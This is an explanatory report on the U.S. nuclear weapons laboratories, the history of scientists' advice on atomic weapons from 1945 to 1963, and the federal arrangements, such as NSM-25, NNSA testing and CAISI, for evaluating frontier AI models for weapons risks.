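# The role of national laboratories such as Los Alamos in advising on AI risk and national security

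## What are the weapons laboratories, and whom do they advise?

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the three laboratories that design and maintain U.S. nuclear weapons. The federal government owns the laboratories, and private contractors run them. Since 2023 the government has also asked their scientists whether artificial intelligence (AI) could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The answers go mainly to the agencies that pay for the work, and outsiders see only part of them.

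The U.S. Department of Energy's (DOE) *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists the three weapons laboratories among the department's 17 national laboratories. Most of the 17 do open research. For example, Fermilab in Illinois studies subatomic particles, and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory works on fusion. The weapons laboratories answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE that maintains the nuclear stockpile and tries to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

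### How three laboratories share one weapon

The US Army set up Los Alamos in 1943, at a remote school in New Mexico, to design and assemble the first atomic bombs. In July 1945, some of the bomb work that did not involve nuclear material moved to an airfield near Albuquerque, and this operation became Sandia in 1949. Livermore, in California, followed in 1952. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Lawrence Livermore Lab*, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence pushed for it. They wanted faster work on the hydrogen bomb and a competitor for the designers at Los Alamos.

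The laboratories' division of the stockpile still reflects that competition. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the arrangement in *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, a report for members of Congress. Los Alamos and Livermore each design complete nuclear explosives. These have a primary, which is a plutonium core (the "pit") surrounded by ordinary explosives, and a secondary, which may contain uranium and lithium. Los Alamos is responsible for the B61 bomb and the W76 and W88 warheads, and Livermore for others including the W80 and W87. Sandia designs the parts that arm, fuze and fire the weapon, and fits the weapon to the missile or aircraft that carries it. Los Alamos also makes new pits, with a target of 30 a year.

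The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and has observed a moratorium on explosive testing since 1992. Since then, the laboratory scientists' central task has been to reach confident judgments about aging warheads without detonating them, using old test data, smaller experiments and computer simulation. The need for simulation is one reason Livermore houses El Capitan, which was the world's top-ranked supercomputer when the laboratory described it in late 2025.

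The laboratories' expertise extends beyond warheads. Livermore has centers for forensic science and for work on dangerous pathogens and toxins, and Sandia has studied how to clean a subway system after an anthrax attack. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for power stations can, with changes, enrich it for bombs. The laboratories also try to prevent proliferation, the spread of weapons, or the means to make them, to states or groups that lack them. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, is an example of proliferation.

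The three laboratories together had about $14.8 billion and 42,000 employees in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025. The figures below come from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026), Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance* (2025) and the funding page of Sandia National Laboratories.

| | Los Alamos | Lawrence Livermore | Sandia |
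|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1943 | 1952 | 1949 |
| Main sites | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Livermore, California | Albuquerque, New Mexico; Livermore, California |
| Main weapons task | Nuclear explosives; pit production | Nuclear explosives | Non-nuclear parts; integration |
| Contractor | Triad National Security | Lawrence Livermore National Security | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia |
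| Budget, 2025 | $5.28 billion | $3.71 billion | $5.77 billion |
| Employees, 2025 | 16,487 | 9,340 | 16,320 |

### Who runs them and who pays

The contractor system dates from World War II. The University of California managed Los Alamos under a contract so secret that the university's president did not know the laboratory's purpose and thought it might be making a death ray. In 1949 President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to take over Sandia through a subsidiary. Today Triad, a partnership of the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research organization Battelle, runs Los Alamos. Honeywell owns the company that runs Sandia, and a consortium that includes the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel runs Livermore. The scientists therefore work for contractors, while the government owns their buildings, equipment and secrets.

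NNSA supervises all this with a small staff. It had around 2,000 federal employees at its headquarters and field offices in 2024, a number Congress limits. The agency oversees about 59,000 contractor employees at eight sites, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). With some 30 contractor employees for each official, NNSA has to rely on the laboratories for much of the technical judgment it needs to supervise them.

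The Defense Department states what it needs from a warhead, NNSA turns that into programs for the laboratories, and Congress authorizes and funds them each year. Other agencies can also buy work from the laboratories. Sandia received about $3.8 billion from NNSA in 2025 and almost $1.4 billion from the Defense Department. Weapons dominate the laboratories' budgets, and advice on AI risk is a small part of their work by comparison. The share for nonproliferation is also modest, at $367 million at Sandia and $267 million at Livermore, where the figure includes counterterrorism. *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request*, from Nuclear Watch New Mexico, charts a request of about $7 billion, with 86% for nuclear weapons and 4.9% for nonproliferation.

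NNSA requested $32.8 billion for the whole agency for fiscal year 2027. *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) puts that at 29% above regular 2026 funding. In its testimony to Senate appropriators, NNSA put the increase at 12% because it also counted 2026 money from a separate tax and spending law.

The government classes all three weapons laboratories as federally funded research and development centers. Federal rules give these centers unusual access to government information and in return require objectivity and freedom from conflicts of interest, which an AI company's own testers cannot offer. But the agency that receives a laboratory's advice also grades the contractor that runs it and decides whether to keep that contractor, and contractors have interests of their own. In 2014 investigators found that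 Sandia's operator at the time, a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin, had spent laboratory funds on lobbying to renew its $2 billion contract. The two companies agreed to pay $4.8 million.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) says that panels of independent experts review its work and send their reports to DOE and NNSA, though some of these experts sit on the contractor's board. The laboratory says the panels "consistently affirmed" the value of its research.

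### How a piece of advice travels

GAO's auditors followed one case closely enough to show the route the laboratories' advice takes. The case concerned buildings and machines, and it is better documented than their advice on AI.

In September 2023 a senior NNSA official ordered a plan for the agency's research facilities through 2045. A team of NNSA officials and contractor representatives ran the project. Laboratory staff told the team which facilities they would need and estimated the scientists, equipment and materials those facilities would require. In July 2024 NNSA finished an internal plan that ranked 46 investments by importance and urgency. It then used the facility list to help prepare a public blueprint. Later, DOE sent Congress detailed costs for seven of the most important and urgent projects as part of its fiscal year 2026 budget justification, the document supporting the President's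 spending request.

NNSA never fully assessed the laboratories' estimates for staff and equipment. Its officials told GAO that they had concentrated on buildings because the blueprint had a deadline. Even when a laboratory is right about what it needs, part of its advice can go unexamined for reasons unrelated to science.

An official finding about an AI model moves up a similar chain. A scientist reports to a laboratory manager, the laboratory reports to the NNSA office that commissioned the work, and NNSA passes the findings it considers important on to the Secretary of Energy, who sits on the White House National Security Council. Findings can also reach other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, the federal group that coordinates national security tests of AI models. At each step, someone shortens the finding and decides who else needs it.

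The laboratories also advise the government more directly. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Science & Technology on a Mission* (2026) records that the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, testified before a House energy subcommittee on February 12, 2025. The laboratory also lends staff to federal agencies as fellows. On one subject, the warheads in their care, the three directors report to the President every year. A 2002 law requires them to assess the warheads, and the Secretaries of Energy and Defense must pass on their reports unchanged.

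Official assessments differ from the papers that laboratory scientists publish in their own names. In an official assessment, the laboratory answers a question from a government sponsor. The sponsor owns the result, which is often classified, and the public may learn only that the work took place. Anyone can read a scientist's paper and examine its methods and reasoning. Before release, reviewers at the laboratory check the paper for secrets and give it a document number, such as the "LA-UR" numbers on Los Alamos papers. The number means that the text is safe to publish, not that Los Alamos, NNSA or DOE agrees with it, so a policy proposal by two Los Alamos physicists represents only their own views.

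### Information that is secret from birth

Secrecy shapes this advice more than the organization chart does, and nuclear secrecy has its own law. Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved the bomb program from the Army to a civilian commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies but kept the category, and with amendments it still applies. It defines Restricted Data as all data concerning:

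- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of such material to produce energy.

Over the decades, the government has released a great deal of information from the category, including most of what a power company needs to run a reactor.

Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas ordinary military information becomes secret when an official classifies it. As the government interprets the law, a student who worked out a usable warhead design using only library books would be holding Restricted Data.

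The courts have never settled whether that reading is compatible with free speech. In 1979, at the government's request, a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The article was based on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar material, and no higher court ruled on the question.

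The definition covers information based on its subject, regardless of who or what wrote it. A chatbot's answer about warhead design could therefore fall within it. An expert's confirmation of that answer could too, because it would tell people that something they could only guess at was correct.

People who handle such material need a security clearance, which is the government's permission to see secrets, granted after a background investigation. DOE's highest level is the Q clearance. Warhead designers at Los Alamos have one, but engineers at AI companies typically do not, so those engineers may be unable to read a full assessment of their own company's product.

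### The words for testing AI, and a new official name

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT or Claude. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm. For example, a chemist might red-team a chatbot by posing as a terrorist and trying to get a nerve agent recipe from it.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. If 5 of 20 beginners complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 9 of another 20 complete it with an AI model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. A model can answer every question in an exam and still give little uplift if the same answers are easy to find elsewhere or if the hard part of the task is the manual work.

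DOE's October 2025 strategy mentions AI models that NNSA's nonproliferation programs use to assess nuclear risks from outside companies' systems. A newer DOE document might describe the same work in different terms, because on September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, does not change earlier regulations, contracts or historical documents.

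The technology is the same, because the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. That definition would include a spam filter, but AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field.

Agencies have adopted the name "super intelligence" unevenly. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both terms in a DOE announcement of awards under the Genesis Mission, the department's program to speed up science with AI. The announcement's headline aim was super intelligence, but half of the 12 project descriptions used "AI". Los Alamos National Laboratory's website now lists "Super Intelligence" among its topics. The term's legal meaning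 may change, because the executive order that introduced it also tells the President's science adviser to draft a new definition for Congress, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* notes.

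## How did weapons scientists advise governments on the atomic bomb?

The first weapons scientists' advice was secret, like much of today's advice on AI. The government has since released most of what they wrote about the atomic bomb, so anyone can compare it with what officials did next. Four cases between 1945 and 1963 are especially well documented: the use of the bomb on Japan, the international control of nuclear energy, the hydrogen bomb, and a ban on nuclear tests.

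### June 1945: two answers about Japan

In the spring of 1945 the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the bomb, expected to have a working weapon by midsummer. Secretary of War Henry Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators that advised President Truman on what to do with it. Four physicists served as the committee's Scientific Panel: Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. On June 1 the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning of what it was, against a war plant surrounded by houses.

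Compton also ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, which had worked out how to produce plutonium. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), a group of the laboratory's scientists formed a committee on the bomb's use soon after Compton told them what the Interim Committee had concluded. The physicist James Franck chaired the new committee.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its lead in nuclear weapons for more than a few years. Physicists in other countries knew the basic science, and a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have uranium. A larger arsenal would not keep the United States safe either, because a rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. In the report's view, only an international agreement could protect American cities,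 and a surprise attack with the new weapon would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. The group therefore proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. The government could still use the weapon against Japan afterward if the United Nations and the American public approved.

Franck and colleagues argued for waiting even if international control was unlikely. In that case, they reasoned, the first explosion would start an arms race, and the United States should put off even a demonstration to lengthen its lead. They allowed one exception, because delay might do more harm than good if Congress and the public would not pay for further work without seeing a result. Army censors later inked out parts of every copy of the report, including one whole sentence.

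The Scientific Panel took the opposite view in a two-page note dated June 16, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). Its members could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They wrote that their colleagues disagreed among themselves, and that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised. That disclaimer seems inconsistent with their advice, since they could not use physics to predict whether Japan's leaders would surrender after watching an explosion on an island.

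Some objections to demonstrating the bomb were technical. Stimson (1947), in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, recalled that a dud would have badly damaged the effort to obtain a surrender, and that even a successful test in New Mexico would not prove that a bomb dropped from an aircraft would work. The United States also had very few bombs.

On June 21 the Interim Committee confirmed its recommendation. One member, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, dissented a few days later and asked for a preliminary warning to Japan. Stimson's assistant summarized the Chicago arguments for him on June 26, and *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, includes that summary. In July the Chicago physicist Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, gathered about 68 signatures on a petition to Truman. Truman had already left for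 Europe and never saw it. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on August 6 and 9 killed more than 100,000 people, most of them civilians.

Officials followed the part of the Panel's advice that fitted their plans and largely ignored the rest, so it is hard to show that the advice changed anything. Stimson called the Interim Committee's role "entirely advisory" and wrote that he had reached the same conclusions independently. He could not remember any responsible member of the government suggesting that the bomb should not be used. The Panel had also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the work before the attack and inviting their ideas on cooperation, but Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

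Franck's group forecast the arms race better than the power of the bomb. They expected the first weapons to be weak and described an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT as ten years away. Within two months, the Nagasaki bomb, a Los Alamos design, reached about 21,000 tons. But they thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four years later, in August 1949.

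### 1946: why inspectors would not be enough

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, and the United States needed a proposal for it. The State Department gave the problem to a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, which appointed a panel of five consultants. The panel was chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity and development agency. Oppenheimer was the only physicist on it, and the other three members were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The panel visited Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and finished its work in under eight weeks.

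Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, started from the common idea of a ban on bombs, with inspectors to enforce it. Historians know their work as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. All five concluded that inspection alone would fail, and their reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Mines, enrichment plants and reactors serve peaceful and military programs alike. If nations promise only not to make bombs, an inspector who finds a plant still has to work out what its owners intend.
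2. No single checkpoint is reliable enough, so inspectors would have to cover every stage from ore to weapon. One plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 of them. They would also have to keep track of where scientists worked and question people of any rank.
3. The inspectors would need to know as much as the operators, because nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. An agency that did no research would soon fall behind.
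4. Able scientists would not want a career of auditing and looking for bad faith. The people they inspected would resent them, and Americans would resent them as much as anyone.
5. Nations would go on competing for uranium and industrial capacity. Each would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret program of its own.

The consultants proposed forbidding nations to carry out the dangerous activities at all. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do all research on nuclear explosives. A uranium mine run by anyone else would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, and other nations would have time to react. The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world to keep a strategic balance among nations. Because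 it would also develop new uses for nuclear energy, it could attract talented staff that a police force could not.

Nations and companies could still do safer work under license, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors. The plan was practical only because uranium is the one natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits are uncommon. Barnard and colleagues wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if clay or iron could yield energy.

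The consultants were too hopeful about "denaturing" plutonium. They believed that producers could mix it so that it would still run a reactor but would not work in a bomb by any known method. They classed large power reactors using such fuel as fairly safe, and about half of all nuclear power might have come from these reactors. In 1977 the US government disclosed that in 1962 it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. The consultants had warned, however, that the line between safe and dangerous would move, and they wanted the authority to keep redrawing it.

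Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a Congressional Research Service study, describes a poor handover. Baruch picked most of his team from banking, and Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to continue under him. One of Baruch's deputies complained that scientists brought the rigidity of their own field to politics.

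In June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the international authority and most of its powers, but let it manage dangerous plants instead of always owning them. Its main additions were penalties for violations, fixed in advance by the treaty, and a rule that no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect a violator. Baruch argued that a nation that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

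Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that nations first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, and then work out how to check compliance. Baruch had offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the American stock only once controls were working, so each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto.

That autumn, the UN commission's technical committee reported that it had found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible. The Soviet member called the finding hypothetical, because most of the information behind it came from the United States. On December 30 the commission endorsed the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the commission's reports in the Security Council in 1948, and the talks stopped in November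 1949.

Dropping Baruch's veto rule, which is often blamed for the plan's failure, would probably not have saved it. Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Wu also faults the Americans for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet requirements. Governments later settled for something closer to what the consultants had rejected. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors check plants that nations own.

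### 1949 to 1954: the hydrogen bomb and its critics

After the Soviet test of 1949, some American scientists wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light nuclei and can be hundreds of times more powerful. Lawrence and Edward Teller, who later advocated for the Livermore laboratory, pressed for a crash program. By then Lilienthal chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the country's bombs and later both promoted and regulated nuclear power. He asked its General Advisory Committee, nine outside experts chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to pursue such a program.

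Eight of the nine met in Washington at the end of October, and all eight advised against a crash program, although they estimated in their report that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They recommended instead producing more material for atomic bombs and developing smaller weapons for the battlefield.

Their objections were mostly moral and political. Six members wrote that the United States should never build such a weapon, because it could serve mainly to exterminate civilians. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi condemned it just as strongly, but wanted the United States to invite other nations to renounce it too. They expected existing instruments to detect a test by any nation that broke the pledge.

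The Atomic Energy Commission's five members split three to two against the hydrogen bomb program, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the weapon. Truman asked for advice from Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Acheson, who had become secretary of state. The three met with Truman for about seven minutes on January 31, 1950. He asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. The advisers said yes, and he ordered the work to continue.

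In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated that the design Teller had been promoting would need far more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, than Teller had assumed, and that the fuel might not burn even then. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a much better approach, and most of the advisers who had objected accepted the program. On November 1, 1952, the United States exploded a device with a yield of about ten megatons, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear weapon in August 1953. Soviet physicists had started work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision, so American restraint alone would probably not have prevented them from building one. Truman never proposed a joint pledge, so it is unknown whether that would have prevented it.

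The government later used Oppenheimer's advice against him. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had favored the hydrogen bomb as a commissioner in 1949. Most of the charges concerned left-wing associations that the Army had largely known about when it put Oppenheimer in charge of Los Alamos, but the charges also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

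A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Teller testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and in June the commissioners agreed, four to one. The commissioners cited his character and associations and denied that they were punishing him for his opinions. Their denial is hard to accept in full, because the board's majority had written that his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbed them. Other advisers could see that a recommendation might be held against them years later.

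In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the 1954 decision. She found that the commission had broken its own rules, but she did not reconsider whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance.

### 1958 to 1963: could anyone hide a nuclear test?

Public fear of radioactive fallout grew during the 1950s, and by 1958 the American and Soviet governments were discussing an end to nuclear testing. Eisenhower proposed that scientists first determine whether a country could test in secret. Experts from Western and Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958. They were instructed to study how to detect tests and to leave the merits of a ban to their governments.

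The experts agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships that would record sound waves, radio signals and ground tremors, and collect radioactive debris. It could identify explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, if inspectors could visit the sites of ambiguous tremors. The experts expected 20 to 100 ambiguous tremors of that size a year. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and to suspend American tests for a year.

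The agreement soon broke down. The experts' conclusions about underground explosions had relied heavily on a single test that Livermore carried out in Nevada in 1957. New tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than expected, so more earthquakes would look like bombs. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity might reduce the shaking of the ground by a factor of up to 300.

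Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, wanted a test ban. He checked Latter's theory that a large underground cavity would muffle a nuclear explosion, found it correct and presented it to the Soviet scientists himself. He still doubted that any government would go to the trouble of secretly digging such a large hole. Teller, who by then directed Livermore, thought the risk of cheating made a ban unacceptable. Even where they could agree about the physics, the two men disagreed about the treaty because they judged the Soviet government and the value of further testing differently. In 1966 the United States exploded a small nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi and found that the cavity weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70.

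Diplomats spent years arguing over inspections. By 1963 the United States wanted at least seven a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain avoided this dispute by signing a treaty on August 5, 1963, that prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations with its own instruments. The treaty permits underground tests. Teller and Livermore's new director, John Foster, opposed it before the Senate, and the director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, supported it. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The laboratories continued testing underground until the 1992 moratorium.

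### When the advice counted

The Geneva and UN technical committee cases both suggest that technical knowledge does not settle policy. The hydrogen bomb design of 1951 is the clearest counterexample. Oppenheimer told the security board in 1954 that the new design was so attractive technically that nobody could argue against trying it. His committee had objected on moral grounds when it was unclear whether the weapon would work, but most of that resistance faded once it looked likely to. Still, no technical result in any of the four cases persuaded one government to trust another.

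Where scientists worked was only a rough guide to their advice. Chicago and Los Alamos scientists tended to give different advice in 1945, as did Livermore and Los Alamos scientists in 1963. But Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, supported military use of the bomb, and Herbert York and Harold Brown, both former directors of Livermore, supported the 1963 test ban treaty. York and Brown had left Livermore by then, so their support does not rule out some influence from an employer.

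Several people also switched between the cautious and the bolder side, and no change of institution explains why. Oppenheimer and Fermi favored using the atomic bomb in 1945 but opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The chemist Glenn Seaborg did almost the reverse. He had served on Franck's committee, but in 1949, as the only absent member of the General Advisory Committee, he wrote to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a hydrogen bomb but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

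Advice tended to count most when it answered a technical question that officials had already asked. Eisenhower's quick response to the Geneva experts fits this pattern well. The General Advisory Committee fits it only in part, because officials had asked for its view and accepted that the weapon was feasible, but rejected the advice not to build it. Acheson's committee is an exception. It was told to study controls and safeguards, but its members decided they could not do so without a complete plan, and the plan they passed on became the core of American policy.

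In 1939, Leo Szilard helped draft a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. No official had asked Szilard for advice on the subject. Roosevelt's new uranium committee met within two weeks of his learning about the letter. Six years later, Szilard tried to get a petition to President Truman, but it did not reach him.

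## Why were the laboratories asked to work on AI risk?

Two directives from President Biden gave the laboratories a part in judging AI. In October 2023 he ordered DOE to prepare tests for weapons risks, and a year later he gave NNSA a more detailed assignment. President Trump has since canceled both. DOE's October 2025 strategy shows that NNSA was still assessing companies' AI systems after the first cancellation, but no public presidential order now requires it to.

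### The order of October 2023

Executive Order 14110 (2023) gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until late July 2024, to plan AI model evaluation tools and "testbeds", which are facilities for running such tests in a repeatable way. The Department of Energy then had to carry out the plan as far as the law and its budget allowed.

At a minimum, the tools had to show whether a model could produce nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to cover abilities that models might gain in the near future. DOE could do the work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". This condition was sensible because a good test of whether a model can help design a weapon also shows how to use the model to design one.

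Other departments were also given work on AI risk. Homeland Security led a 180-day study, in consultation with DOE, of whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its main concern was biological weapons. The Commerce Department was to collect reports from companies training the largest models, at first those that took more than 10^26 computing operations. Until Commerce had written guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and self-replicating AI, but not on nuclear weapons.

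Biden also gave DOE some AI work that had little to do with weapons. The department was to help build AI models for science, open its computers to more partners and set up an office to coordinate AI work across all 17 national laboratories. DOE launched the office that December.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), another order that month directed officials to end the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced AI. By then NNSA had a second, much more specific assignment in a separate document that the revocation did not cancel.

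### What NNSA had to build

That document was the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden signed on October 24, 2024. Officials call it NSM-25. It gave DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, 120 days to "seek to develop" the ability to test AI models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. NNSA's new system had to include:

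- facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data and classified information about threats;
- automated evaluations, which NNSA would update regularly;
- an interface through which people could red-team a model;
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models into the facilities quickly and securely.

The last item covered the government's own models, companies' private ones and "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The two kinds of test complement each other because an automated evaluation can put the same questions to every new model, so officials can compare models, while a human expert can follow up on a promising-looking answer and test the model further.

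NNSA had to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model within 180 days, and no more than 30 days after receiving the model. Testers were to examine the model largely as the developer had built it and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training on specialized material. Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further and remove its protections.

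DOE had to send the president an assessment through the national security adviser within 270 days, and then every year. It had to summarize the findings on each model, recommend whether any problems needed correcting, and judge whether the test methods were adequate. Corrections could include steps to keep Restricted Data from leaking. Requiring a review of the methods was a good idea, although the testers would be judging their own work. The report would probably be classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether DOE delivered the first one.

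Biden's officials designed the program, but its three deadlines fell in February, April and July 2025, so the Trump administration had to decide how seriously to take it.

The memorandum also could not appropriate money, and because testing was voluntary, NNSA could not make a company cooperate. The 30-day period began only when NNSA received a model at a suitable level of classification.

### Nuclear questions to NNSA, companies to Commerce

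The memorandum made the US AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department body, the government's main contact for AI developers. The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before release, including tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability of AI systems to act on their own. The memorandum excluded nuclear risk from the institute's role and gave the lead on it to the Department of Energy.

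| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE, mainly through NNSA | DOE, mainly through NNSA |
| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency |
| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute | Joint plan by DOE, Homeland Security and the institute; DOE pilot project |
| AI acting on its own | AI Safety Institute | No agency named |

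DOE's part in chemical and biological testing was therefore more tentative. The department had 270 days to set up a pilot project offering expertise and facilities for classified tests. The agencies also had to keep anyone from mistaking the evaluations for work on offensive weapons. The United States has renounced biological weapons by treaty, so a secret federal project that used a chatbot to find easier ways of making them could look like a violation.

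NNSA led on nuclear risk, but the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, dealt with the companies about the findings. Any agency that tested a model had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If an agency decided that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute was to tell the developer. A worrying result at Los Alamos would go to NNSA, then to the institute, and then to the company, whose engineers might lack the clearance to read it.

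In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the center as industry's main contact and left it in charge of unclassified evaluations. Its examples of the risks CAISI would study were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department again left out nuclear weapons, but this time it did not say who was responsible for them.

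The boundary between classified and unclassified work has since become less clear. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also support testing in classified environments. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards weakened or removed. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, so a company that deals only with the Commerce Department may still have its model examined by nuclear specialists.

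CAISI is small for its central role. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, far less than Sandia alone receives for nonproliferation. As of November 2026, the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has also been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about its work predate the change.

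### The TRAINS Taskforce

Several agencies were testing the same models, so their work had to be coordinated. On November 20, 2024, four weeks after Biden's memorandum, the AI Safety Institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The institute chaired the taskforce, and CAISI now does. The first members came from DOE, Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency. They agreed to work together on evaluation methods, risk assessments, and red-teaming exercises.

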